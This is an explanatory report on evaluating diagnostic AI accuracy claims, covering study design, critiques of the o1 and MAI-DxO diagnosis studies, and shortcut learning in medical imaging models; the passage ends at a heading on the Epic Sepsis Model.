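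In the United Kingdom, diagnostic software falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law. Some decision support software is in the lowest risk class, where makers declare their own compliance. Great Britain also accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark. In 2021 the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, published principles for good machine learning practice with the FDA and Health Canada, covering data quality, validation and human-centred design. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care. The commission's recommendations do not change a maker's legal duties until the government or the regulator acts on them.

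## Reading an accuracy claim

Regulators publish little of the evidence behind most devices, so doctors and hospitals often have to rely on published studies to judge how well a system diagnoses. Most readers see a study's results as two numbers, one for the AI and one for doctors, and both depend on how the researchers designed the study. The six questions below cover the design choices that matter most. Their order matters because a narrow confidence interval is of little use if the study enrolled the wrong patients.

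### Six questions to ask

1. Who were the patients? Advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease. Suppose the invented pneumonia system catches 98% of advanced cases and 82% of early ones. In an emergency department where half the cases are early, its sensitivity is 90%. In a study that recruited only advanced cases, the same software would score 98%. Leaving out the unusable images inflates the score too.

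2. How did the researchers fix the true diagnosis? The reference standard should apply to everyone and be independent of the system. Take the 1,000 patients from the first table in this report, and suppose that only flagged patients get a confirmatory CT scan. The scans confirm the 90 true positives. Of the 10 missed patients, perhaps 2 come back sicker and get a diagnosis, and the study counts the other 8 as healthy. Sensitivity then appears to be 90 out of 92, or 98%. Experts who see the system's output before they settle the diagnosis can also inflate the score, because they may lean towards it.

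3. Could the test cases have been in the training data? A system may get a case right because it has met the answer before. If a fifth of the test films came from the training set and the system got all of those right, an overall score of 90% would mean only 87.5% on new films. The risk is greater with an LLM, which has learned from a huge amount of text that its maker rarely discloses.

4. What could the comparison group use? This doesn't change the AI's score, but it changes how good the score looks. Doctors at work look things up, ask colleagues and refer patients to specialists. If a study forbids all this, the doctors do worse and the AI's lead grows.

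5. How did the graders count the answers? A list of ten diagnoses has more chances of containing the right one than a single answer does. Scores also rise if graders accept near misses, if they favour answers they know came from the AI, or if researchers pick the system's cut-off after looking at the results.

6. How wide are the confidence intervals? If the system finds 90 of 100 sick patients, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%. If it finds 9 of 10, the interval runs from about 60% to 98%. Small studies produce more lucky results, and makers are more likely to advertise the lucky ones. The interval only covers chance, so it makes no allowance for a poor answer to any of the other questions.

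### An OpenAI model on published cases

Two studies in the journal *Science* in 2026 produced headlines about AI beating doctors. One, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, April 2026), reported five experiments with written cases and one with real emergency patients. The experiments used OpenAI's o1-preview, an LLM designed to reason through a problem before answering, and its successor, o1. Both models date from late 2024, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

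The largest set of written cases came from the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), in which an expert reasons through a difficult case before learning the answer. Researchers have tested diagnostic programs on these cases since the 1950s. On 143 of them, the score for o1-preview's answers depends on what the graders count as correct. The model put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of cases and included it somewhere in its list in 78.3% (95% confidence interval 70.7% to 84.8%). The figure rises to 97.9% if very close or merely helpful suggestions also count.

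The journal had published most of these cases before the model's training data ended in October 2023. Brodeur and colleagues found that the model was correct on 87 of the 109 older cases (79.8%) and 25 of the 34 newer ones (73.5%), a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few newer cases, a real drop of 20 points would also fit the data. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, thought it unlikely that the results were contaminated by cases the model had seen in training, but that only a prospective study could settle the matter.

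The most quoted result, 89% for o1-preview against 34% for doctors, comes from five cases that tested how to manage a patient, which is a different skill from diagnosis. On six diagnostic cases that have never been public, the model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for doctors using conventional resources. That difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.055). In another experiment, the model listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than doctors listed.

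### The 76 emergency patients

The emergency experiment is the strongest part of the study, because the AI and the doctors worked from the same real records and the graders did not know whose answers they were reading. The researchers randomly chose patients admitted through the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They extracted the text of each record at three points in the visit. At each point, two AI models (o1 and the older GPT-4o) and two internal medicine physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses. The table gives the share of the 76 patients for whom the list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

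| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Evaluation by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two points, and even there the samples were small. The 67.1% at triage is 51 of 76 patients, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 56% to 77%.

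*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, describes the method in more detail. The word "superhuman" was dropped from the title before publication. Two internists on the research team determined each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits, and then graded how close each list came to it. Another program had rewritten all the lists in a common format, and the graders could rarely guess which ones came from an AI, so they had little opportunity to favour it. However, before they discussed their differences, they had given the same grade to only 54% of the lists.

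According to the preprint, the text o1 read at the admission stage included the treating doctors' assessment and plan. The 81.6% therefore partly measures how well o1 used other doctors' conclusions. The comparison with the two physicians is still fair because they had the same text, but the figure cannot predict how o1 would do with a patient no doctor had seen. The triage figure is a better guide to that, although even the triage notes contained a presumptive diagnosis.

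An LLM's lead over doctors can be largest at the stage where the LLM is least reliable. At triage, o1's list of possible diagnoses left out the correct one for a third of the patients. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 LLMs on 29 standard cases and likewise found that the models did worst at differential diagnosis and better at the final diagnosis.

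### Diagnosing one step at a time

In both the case conferences and the emergency experiment, the model received a prepared text and did not have to ask for anything. In practice, much of the skill in diagnosis is deciding what to ask and which test to order. Microsoft built a test of this skill and a system to take it, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) explains the design, and the *Science* paper on it appeared on 22 October 2026.

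Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The diagnostician, whether an AI or a doctor, can then ask a question, order a specific test or commit to a final diagnosis. An LLM called the Gatekeeper has the complete case file and releases only the findings that the diagnostician requests. If the diagnostician orders a test that the file does not mention, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Another LLM, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores 4 or above, which means that treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis. The study also adds up the estimated price of the tests.

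Invented findings and an AI judge can both introduce error, and the preprint reports checks on each. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis. Physicians also graded 112 final diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge on five, four of which the Judge had graded too strictly.

MAI-DxO is an orchestration, a set of instructions and steps around an existing LLM. The LLM plays five doctors in turn. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks the others' work for errors.

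In the preprint's best example, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model by itself focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. With the orchestration, o3 listed toxins in the hospital as a possible cause from the start, and its questions covered hand sanitizer. It reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

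### The MAI-DxO results under the same questions

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the main results of the October paper. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 NEJM cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, and 80.3% of 325 emergency cases, compared with 46.8%. Chance is not a serious concern with this many cases, since the 95% intervals for the system are roughly 79% to 87% and 76% to 84%.

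The choice of patients matters more, because NEJM selects cases that are difficult and instructive. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives. The 83% is the share of seriously ill patients whose disease the system named correctly. It doesn't measure specificity, so nobody can use it to estimate how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold.

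The emergency cases are more ordinary, but they were also selected. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, the researchers started with 488 patients admitted to hospital after an emergency visit and set 163 aside for development. They required an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and excluded patients who went straight to intensive care. The records come from *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), a Beth Israel Deaconess database covering 2011 to 2019. The same hospital supplied the 76 patients in the April study, so good results in both studies are weak evidence of how the AI would perform at other hospitals.

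The reference standard for these records also deserves attention. When clinicians reviewed 71 of them, they corrected 13 of the diagnoses, or 18%. If the records that nobody reviewed contain errors at the same rate, a perfect diagnostician would get almost a fifth of them "wrong", and a system could gain points by agreeing with a mistaken label. (The rate might be lower in the rest, if the reviewers chose doubtful records.)

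Leakage from the training data seems a smaller problem. For the preprint, the researchers held back the 56 newest NEJM cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the older ones. This protection is weaker in the October paper, which also used GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released in April 2026, after NEJM had published all the cases. The emergency records are harder to obtain. *MIMIC-IV-ED Demo* (Horng and Mark, 2023) explains that users must verify their identity, complete training and sign a data use agreement.

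The comparison group has changed since the preprint. The 21 physicians in the preprint, all generalists, could not use search engines, LLMs or any other online source, because the answers to NEJM cases are online. They got 19.9% right. In the October paper, physicians could consult reference materials and got 36.1% right, though other differences between the two versions may have contributed to the higher score. MAI-DxO's score barely changed, so it went from being about four times as accurate as the physicians to a little over twice as accurate.

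Even so, the comparison did not include the people who normally treat such patients. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases this complex. A comparison with a hospital team might well have shown a much smaller gap.

The gap between AI and physicians also depends on how difficult the cases are. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists a study by Ferber and colleagues that simulated emergency care with hospital records covering only eight diagnoses. Ten physicians, some of them specialists, reached 78.1% accuracy, and the AI reached 87.8%. The AI's lead was about 10 points, compared with 33 points on Microsoft's emergency cases.

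### What the orchestration added

Microsoft also ran the LLMs without the orchestration, which makes it possible to separate its effect from that of the underlying model. UA.News and Inc. Russia report these results:

| Model | Cases | By itself | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | NEJM | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | NEJM | 72% | almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | NEJM | 46.4% | almost 69% |
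| GPT-5.5 | Emergency | about 85% | about 85% |

GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt did more than twice as well as the doctors on the NEJM cases. Adding the orchestration raised its score by about four points and cut the estimated cost of tests from $8,400 to about $5,400 per case. The orchestration helped the weaker Gemini model far more, but Gemini still did worse than GPT-5 without it. On the emergency cases, the orchestration made no significant difference to accuracy or cost.

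Microsoft's researchers replied that gains shrink as models approach the theoretical limit of accuracy, and a company representative added that the orchestration is meant to optimize accuracy and cost together. The point about limits does not fit the NEJM results very well, since GPT-5.5 gained about 15 points and scored higher than GPT-5. It might fit the emergency cases if errors in the reference diagnoses keep any system from scoring much above 85%. On these figures, a hospital that mostly sees ordinary emergencies would have little reason to pay extra for the orchestration.

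### The critics and the researchers' replies

The April study drew more criticism than the October one, partly because of how the press reported it. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, published in You Can Know Things, Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, objected that the study had not tested any emergency doctors. The two physicians were internists, and they fell behind at the stages that emergency doctors usually handle. She also argued that emergency doctors first try to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. An emergency doctor who can list only five diagnoses may include a heart attack and leave out heartburn, then lose a point when the patient turns out to have heartburn. She would rather know how often the AI misses deadly conditions.

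In their paper, Brodeur and colleagues largely concede the point about triage. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency decisions often centre on triage, immediate management and where to send the patient next. The choice of internists is harder to defend, although all 76 patients ended up in internal medicine or intensive care. NPR corrected its headline after Panthagani's article.

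A second objection, made by the blogger allenlimd in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, is that several of the scoring schemes reward long answers. In the management cases, one question about weight loss offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts none for unnecessary tests. In one NEJM case, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient with Crohn's disease, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful". In most of the experiments, the doctors' scores also came from earlier publications with different graders.

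This criticism is convincing for the comparison of 89% with 34%, and the paper's list of limitations does not address it. The criticism is much weaker against the emergency experiment, in which everyone could list at most five diagnoses and the same graders scored all the lists. Allenlimd also considers that experiment the best evidence in the paper, but wrongly describes the 67.1% as the share of patients for whom the AI put the correct diagnosis first.

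In an interview with Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, described the study as evidence that the models' diagnostic performance holds up with real clinical data, not just tidy written cases. He added that deploying a model would not by itself improve patient care, and that LLMs are poor at examining patients and tracking down information. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), he acknowledged that the AI would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

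Nori and colleagues at Microsoft anticipated the complaint about missing specialists. They argue that no single doctor could master the full range of NEJM cases, and they ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. The question is fair, but their study compares the system only with individual physicians.

### What the results establish

LLMs can now make the correct diagnosis from written information more often than individual generalist doctors can. This holds for rare and confusing published cases and, by a smaller margin in the April study, for patients admitted through one Boston emergency department. It also holds when the AI has to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. The flaws in scoring and comparison groups affect the size of the lead but are unlikely to account for all of it.

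Neither study was designed to measure how often an LLM would raise a false alarm in a healthy person, or how well it would handle an image, a physical examination or a patient who gives a confused account. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that the April study did not analyse where the model fails. Its errors could be concentrated among older patients or people who don't speak English, and readers could not tell from the average.

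Accuracy is also a poor measure of how likely a system is to cause harm. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes NOHARM, a benchmark built from primary care doctors' real requests for specialist advice. Across 31 LLMs, recommendations with the potential for severe harm occurred in up to 22.2% of cases, and safety correlated only moderately with scores on existing medical tests. Separate trials are needed to test whether doctors make better decisions with such a system, and this report covers them later.

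Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan to study MAI-DxO in the hospital. According to Inc. Russia, patients will go through the usual triage, consultations, tests and treatment, while the system produces recommendations in parallel for those who consent. Researchers will compare these with the doctors' decisions. Lapid reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Reuters) that the first task will be triage in the emergency waiting room. The study will use findings from real patients, including some who turn out to have nothing serious, instead of the Gatekeeper's invented ones. But if the recommendations only run alongside normal care, the study cannot establish whether patients do better because of them.

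### Checklists for reporting and bias

Researchers have drawn up reporting checklists so that a paper itself answers questions like these. STARD-AI, which Sounderajah and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. Its 40 items require a paper to state, among other things, how the researchers selected patients, what the reference standard was, whether the people applying it knew the AI's result, where the data came from, and how the researchers split the data between training and testing. A paper must also report confidence intervals and discuss whether the system is fair to different groups of patients.

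TRIPOD+AI, by Collins and colleagues in the *BMJ* (2024), covers models that predict a probability, such as the risk scores that set off alerts in intensive care. Under its 27 items, a paper should report much of the same information, as well as why the sample size was chosen, how missing data were handled and whether the code is available.

A paper can describe a bad design in full and still satisfy both checklists. PROBAST+AI, which Moons and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2025, is a tool for judging the design. It has 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they tested it, grouped into four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. A serious fault in any one area is normally enough for a rating of high risk of bias.

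Reviews that used older versions of these tools rated most studies at high risk of bias. Nagendran and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2020) examined 81 studies that compared deep learning with clinicians on medical images. They rated 58 at high risk, and the typical study compared the AI with only four experts. Yet 61 of the 81 abstracts described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians. Takita and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) reviewed 83 studies of diagnosis by generative AI and rated 76% at high risk, mainly because test sets were small and nobody outside the companies that made the models could examine the training data.

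Better reporting can fix many of these faults, but researchers who test a commercial LLM cannot disclose training data they have never seen. They can instead test it on cases newer than the model or on records that were never public. A hospital considering a system can ask the maker whether the training data included any of the cases used to measure its accuracy.

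## Finding out whether the system is right for the wrong reasons

A study can satisfy all six questions in the previous section and still measure the wrong skill, because the system may rely on a shortcut, such as detecting the use of the portable X-ray machine described earlier.

### How a shortcut gets into a system

Developers train a neural network by feeding it labelled examples and adjusting its weights, which often number in the millions, so that its outputs match the labels more closely. This procedure strengthens the network's response to any feature that helps to predict the label, whether or not the feature is medical.

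Suppose the training hospital used its portable X-ray machine for 90 of its 100 pneumonia patients and for 90 of its 900 other patients. A system that flagged every portable film, whatever the lungs showed, would have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Portable films may also differ from the others across the whole image, and such a difference is easier to learn than a faint shadow in one lung.

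Developers usually test a system on films they set aside from the same hospital. This system, which flags films taken on portable machines, would still score 90% on that test. But it would flag everyone at a hospital that uses portable machines for every emergency patient, making its specificity zero, and nobody at a hospital without them.

### Pneumonia models that recognized the hospital

The best-known demonstration is by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested them on new X-rays from the same source and from other sources.

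Pneumonia was labeled on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films, but on only 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's, so anyone who knew which hospital a film came from could make a good guess at its label. Most of the Mount Sinai films were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labels there were also more liberal, since they included pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

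The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those two sources and 0.815 on films from Indiana. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the network kept 73% of its advantage over guessing. Zech and colleagues also calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, while ignoring the lungs, would give an AUC of 0.861. When they scored the network on each hospital's films separately, so that identifying the hospital no longer helped, its AUC fell to 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

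Another network, trained to identify the hospital each film came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. A further network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient portable films from its emergency department ones without error. The researchers noticed only afterwards, when they looked through the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency films were stored with black and white inverted.

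None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue, so Zech and colleagues tested the idea by drawing samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changing only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new films from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana films. The Indiana films included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so both Indiana figures are imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using a shortcut.

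### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many groups built systems to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Several took their positive films from one collection and their negative films from another, so any feature that distinguished the collections also distinguished positive films from negative ones. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system using 408 positive films that others had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative films from NIH. The system lost half of its predictive performance when they tested it on X-rays from Spain.

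The researchers then edited the films. Heat maps had highlighted the left and right markers, which looked different in the two collections, so they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative film. This raised the system's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative film about a millionfold. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the film, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the odds.

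DeGrave and colleagues expected a second dataset, with positives and negatives from the same region of Spain, to be safer. But systems trained on it also did well on test films from the same dataset and badly on films from elsewhere. The positives and negatives still came from separate collections, made at different times. A follow-up, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, checked four COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative films. It found them in a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in the other three, which medical professionals had curated. This is encouraging, but the check covered only some possible shortcuts.

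### Testing on data from a new source

These cases made testing on outside data the standard first check. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four large public X-ray datasets and tested them on the other three. Performance fell substantially, even though Rafferty and Rajan had removed an obvious difference between the sources by using only one type of view.

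If performance falls at a new hospital, something the system relied on did not carry over. It may have relied on a shortcut, but the new hospital might also have milder cases or label its films differently. DeGrave and colleagues tested one such explanation by counting films as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop in performance remained.

A system that scores consistently across hospitals can still be relying on a shortcut, because some shortcuts work at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A system that learned to detect the tube could score well at every hospital and still miss patients who have not been treated yet.

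### Taking the evidence away

A more direct test is to remove the evidence and see how far the score falls. This is easy with a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question together, because the tester can send the question without the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Microsoft Research, applies this test to multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. *PathoJev* (2026) reports the same test for two sizes of a model that answers questions about pathology slides.

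| Questions | Model | With image | Without image | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,141 from JAMA | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 96% |
| 743 from NEJM | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 84% |
| 175 from NEJM that clinicians judged to need the image | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 57% |
| The same 175 | GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 7% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | PathoJev, large | 95.1% | 86.2% | 91% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | PathoJev, small | 94.6% | 62.1% | 66% |

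Without the images, GPT-5 scored above the 20% that guessing would earn on the 175 questions, so it either used clues in the text or the options, or had memorized questions that were already online. GPT-4o scored far below chance because it usually refused to answer without the image, which would be the right response in a clinic.

The last column can wrongly suggest that one model uses the slides less than another. The two PathoJev models are equally good with the image, but the large one is 24 points better without it. *PathoJev* also includes a test in which the same statement is true of one patient's slide and false of another's, so the text cannot help. Both models had an AUC of 0.73 on that test, and a text-only control had 0.51. The large model therefore used the slides just as well as the small one and was better at guessing without them.

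*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. This figure doesn't correct for lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, which make up one of the six benchmarks, a model that scores 80% with the image and guesses at random without it would still keep 62.5% of its accuracy.

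Their other results are harder to explain by luck. They trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On a held-out test, it beat all the leading image-reading models, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions must have given away many of the answers.

Models also described images that nobody had sent. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind, with a note that one file was attached when none was. It named diseases far more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses. If an upload failed in a hospital, the doctor could receive a confident report based on no image. GPT-5.1 scored lower in most categories when it was told that the image was missing and that it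 should guess, so a developer who tests that way will underestimate the problem.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced all of their models in these two studies, so the percentages do not describe their current models, but the cause of those results may well persist. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that when a question gives away most of the answer, a model that ignores the image can do almost as well in training as one that uses it, and that more data of the same kind will not widen the gap. Across the ten domains it covers, using the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

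Changing the prompt sometimes stops a model from diagnosing a lesion that isn't visible. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers covered the main lesion in 200 skin images. Google's MedGemma-4B still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, typically basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When prompted to describe the lesion first, it declined to diagnose in 72%.

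### Changing the image

Swapping markers, as DeGrave and colleagues did, changes a detail that should not matter. If the answer changes, the system is relying on that detail. A good test also includes a change that *should* alter the answer, because a system that ignores the image entirely would pass the first part.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, combined the two approaches. They asked eight openly available systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, giving two of the systems only the text. Then they kept the question and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. The answer should stay the same if both patients have the finding or both lack it, and change if only one has it.

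Four systems used the image only partly. They kept 74% to 82% of their correct answers when the label stayed the same, but flipped only 48% to 60% when it changed. Mistral-Small-4 changed about 14% of its correct answers when the label stayed the same and 15% when it changed, so its changes had little to do with the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to everything. Its 47.9% accuracy on the full set does not reveal this, since a text-only system scored 55.3%.

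Gu and colleagues made a similar swap on 40 NEJM questions, replacing each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this as reliance on memorized pairs of images and answers, but concede that the new images may have been harder. Still, GPT-5 must have used the new image about half the time, because a model that ignored the images would have repeated its old answers and got nearly all the new questions wrong.

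### Changing the answer options

A model can also take a shortcut on exam questions by learning which option tends to go with which wording. Reordering the options should not affect its accuracy. On the 175 questions that needed an image, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 32.0% after reordering, while its accuracy with the image rose slightly. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's accuracy without the image dropped to 20%, the level expected from chance. Much of its earlier success had come from familiar combinations of options.

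*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead replaced the correct option in 68 written exam questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now correct. DeepSeek-R1 kept 90% of its original score, o3-mini 83% and Llama 3.3 53%. Newer models have since replaced all three. *From Small to Large* (2026) hid the options altogether, which cut the average accuracy of twelve models from 82.3% to 50.9%. They kept 62% of their original score.

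These last two changes also make the question harder. To choose "none of the other answers", a model has to rule out every alternative. A doctor might do worse on such questions too, so not all of the drop can be attributed to shortcuts. The drop does mean that multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of how a model would perform in clinical work, where nobody supplies the options. The two *Science* studies in the previous section avoid this problem because the models had to produce the diagnoses themselves.

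### Checking for the hospital or the scanner

In the last test, testers freeze the system and train a simple classifier to identify the hospital an image came from, using the system's internal output. If the classifier fails, the system is unlikely to be using the hospital as a shortcut. Success shows that the output contains information about the hospital, but not that the system uses that information to make its diagnosis.

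In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) tested how well brain scans from six sites could be matched to the site they came from, with a score of 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect. A model trained on about 41,000 brain scans scored 0.95, and an untrained copy with random weights scored 0.96. The raw scans, shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 points and passed through no model, scored 0.95. The information about the site was already in the scans, and training had not added to it.

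A positive result therefore shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the system uses it. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, such as equalizing the disease rate between hospitals, as Zech and colleagues did.

### A worked example

Suppose a new version of the invented system receives the emergency doctor's note along with the film. The maker tests it on 100 patients, half of whom have pneumonia, and it gets 90 right. Without the films it gets 72 right, so it keeps 80% of its score. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese licensing exams, sorts the answers to such a test into four groups, which here might be:

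| | Right without film | Wrong without film |
|---|---|---|
| Right with film | 66 | 24 |
| Wrong with film | 6 | 4 |

The system scored 90% with the films and notes but 72% with the notes alone, so its maker may conclude that the 90% does not measure how well it reads films. The score could fall at a hospital where doctors write shorter notes. The film does contribute, because adding it corrected 24 answers and spoiled 6. Guessing would score 50%, so without the film the system kept 22 of its 40 points above chance, or 55%. This is a fairer measure of what it kept than the 80% found by dividing 72 by 90.

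The 66 cases the system got right both with and without the film don't show that it ignored the film, because it may have used the film when it had one and relied on the note when it did not. To find out, the maker can keep those 66 notes and attach films from patients with the opposite diagnosis. If the system changes its answer in 60 cases, its answers usually depend on the film. If it changes its answer in only 5, they usually depend on the note, and the system would probably miss a pneumonia that the doctor had not already suspected.

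### Doctors use context too

A radiologist who notices that an X-ray was taken with a portable machine can infer that the patient was too ill to stand, and may look harder for pneumonia. Zech and colleagues list the lack of patient history as a limitation of their models, because doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms as well as the film. It seems unfair to call the use of context a shortcut only when software does it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that the scanner or hospital may be related to how severe or common a disease is, so forcing a model to ignore it can discard legitimate clinical information.

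This is a good argument against treating all context as contamination, but it does not justify the systems in this section. A radiologist who moves to a hospital where every film is portable will soon stop treating that as a clue, while a system with fixed weights cannot adjust. Some context also arrives too late to be useful. A chest tube is excellent evidence of a collapsed lung because another doctor has already diagnosed it. Radiologists also depend on context less than the comparison implies. In a test by Lotfinia and colleagues on 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

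Even legitimate context can mislead a doctor who does not know that the system uses it. An emergency doctor who suspects pneumonia because of a cough and fever will write those symptoms in the note. If the system flags the patient largely because of that note, she may mistake the flag for independent confirmation of her suspicion.

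## Validating the system at the hospital that will use it

A system that responds to real signs of disease can still perform well at one hospital and poorly at the next. External validation tests a finished system on patients from places or periods not included in its development data. Local validation is the same test at the hospital that will use the system, with that hospital's patients and equipment.

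### Why performance changes between hospitals

A flag is less likely to be correct when the disease is rarer. Suppose a hospital uses the invented system, which has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 2% of its patients have the disease instead of the 10% in this report's first table. Of 1,000 patients, 20 are sick. The system finds 18 of them, misses 2 and raises 98 false alarms. The positive predictive value is 18 out of 116, or about 16%, down from 50%. The software has not changed, but its users see more than five false alarms for every correct flag.

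Sensitivity and specificity often change as well. On a ward full of very ill people, many patients without the disease look as if they have it, so specificity falls. Equipment and routine also affect accuracy. A scanner may produce images unlike those in the training data, and if the laboratory is slow, a risk score has to be calculated from little data in the first hour.

Hospitals also record diagnoses differently. If a developer uses billing codes to identify which patients had a disease, the system partly learns how the training hospitals billed. The system may also make its prediction after treatment has begun. If the health record shows an order for antibiotics, an infection is easy to predict, but the prediction is nearly useless because the doctor already suspects one.

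### The Epic Sepsis Model

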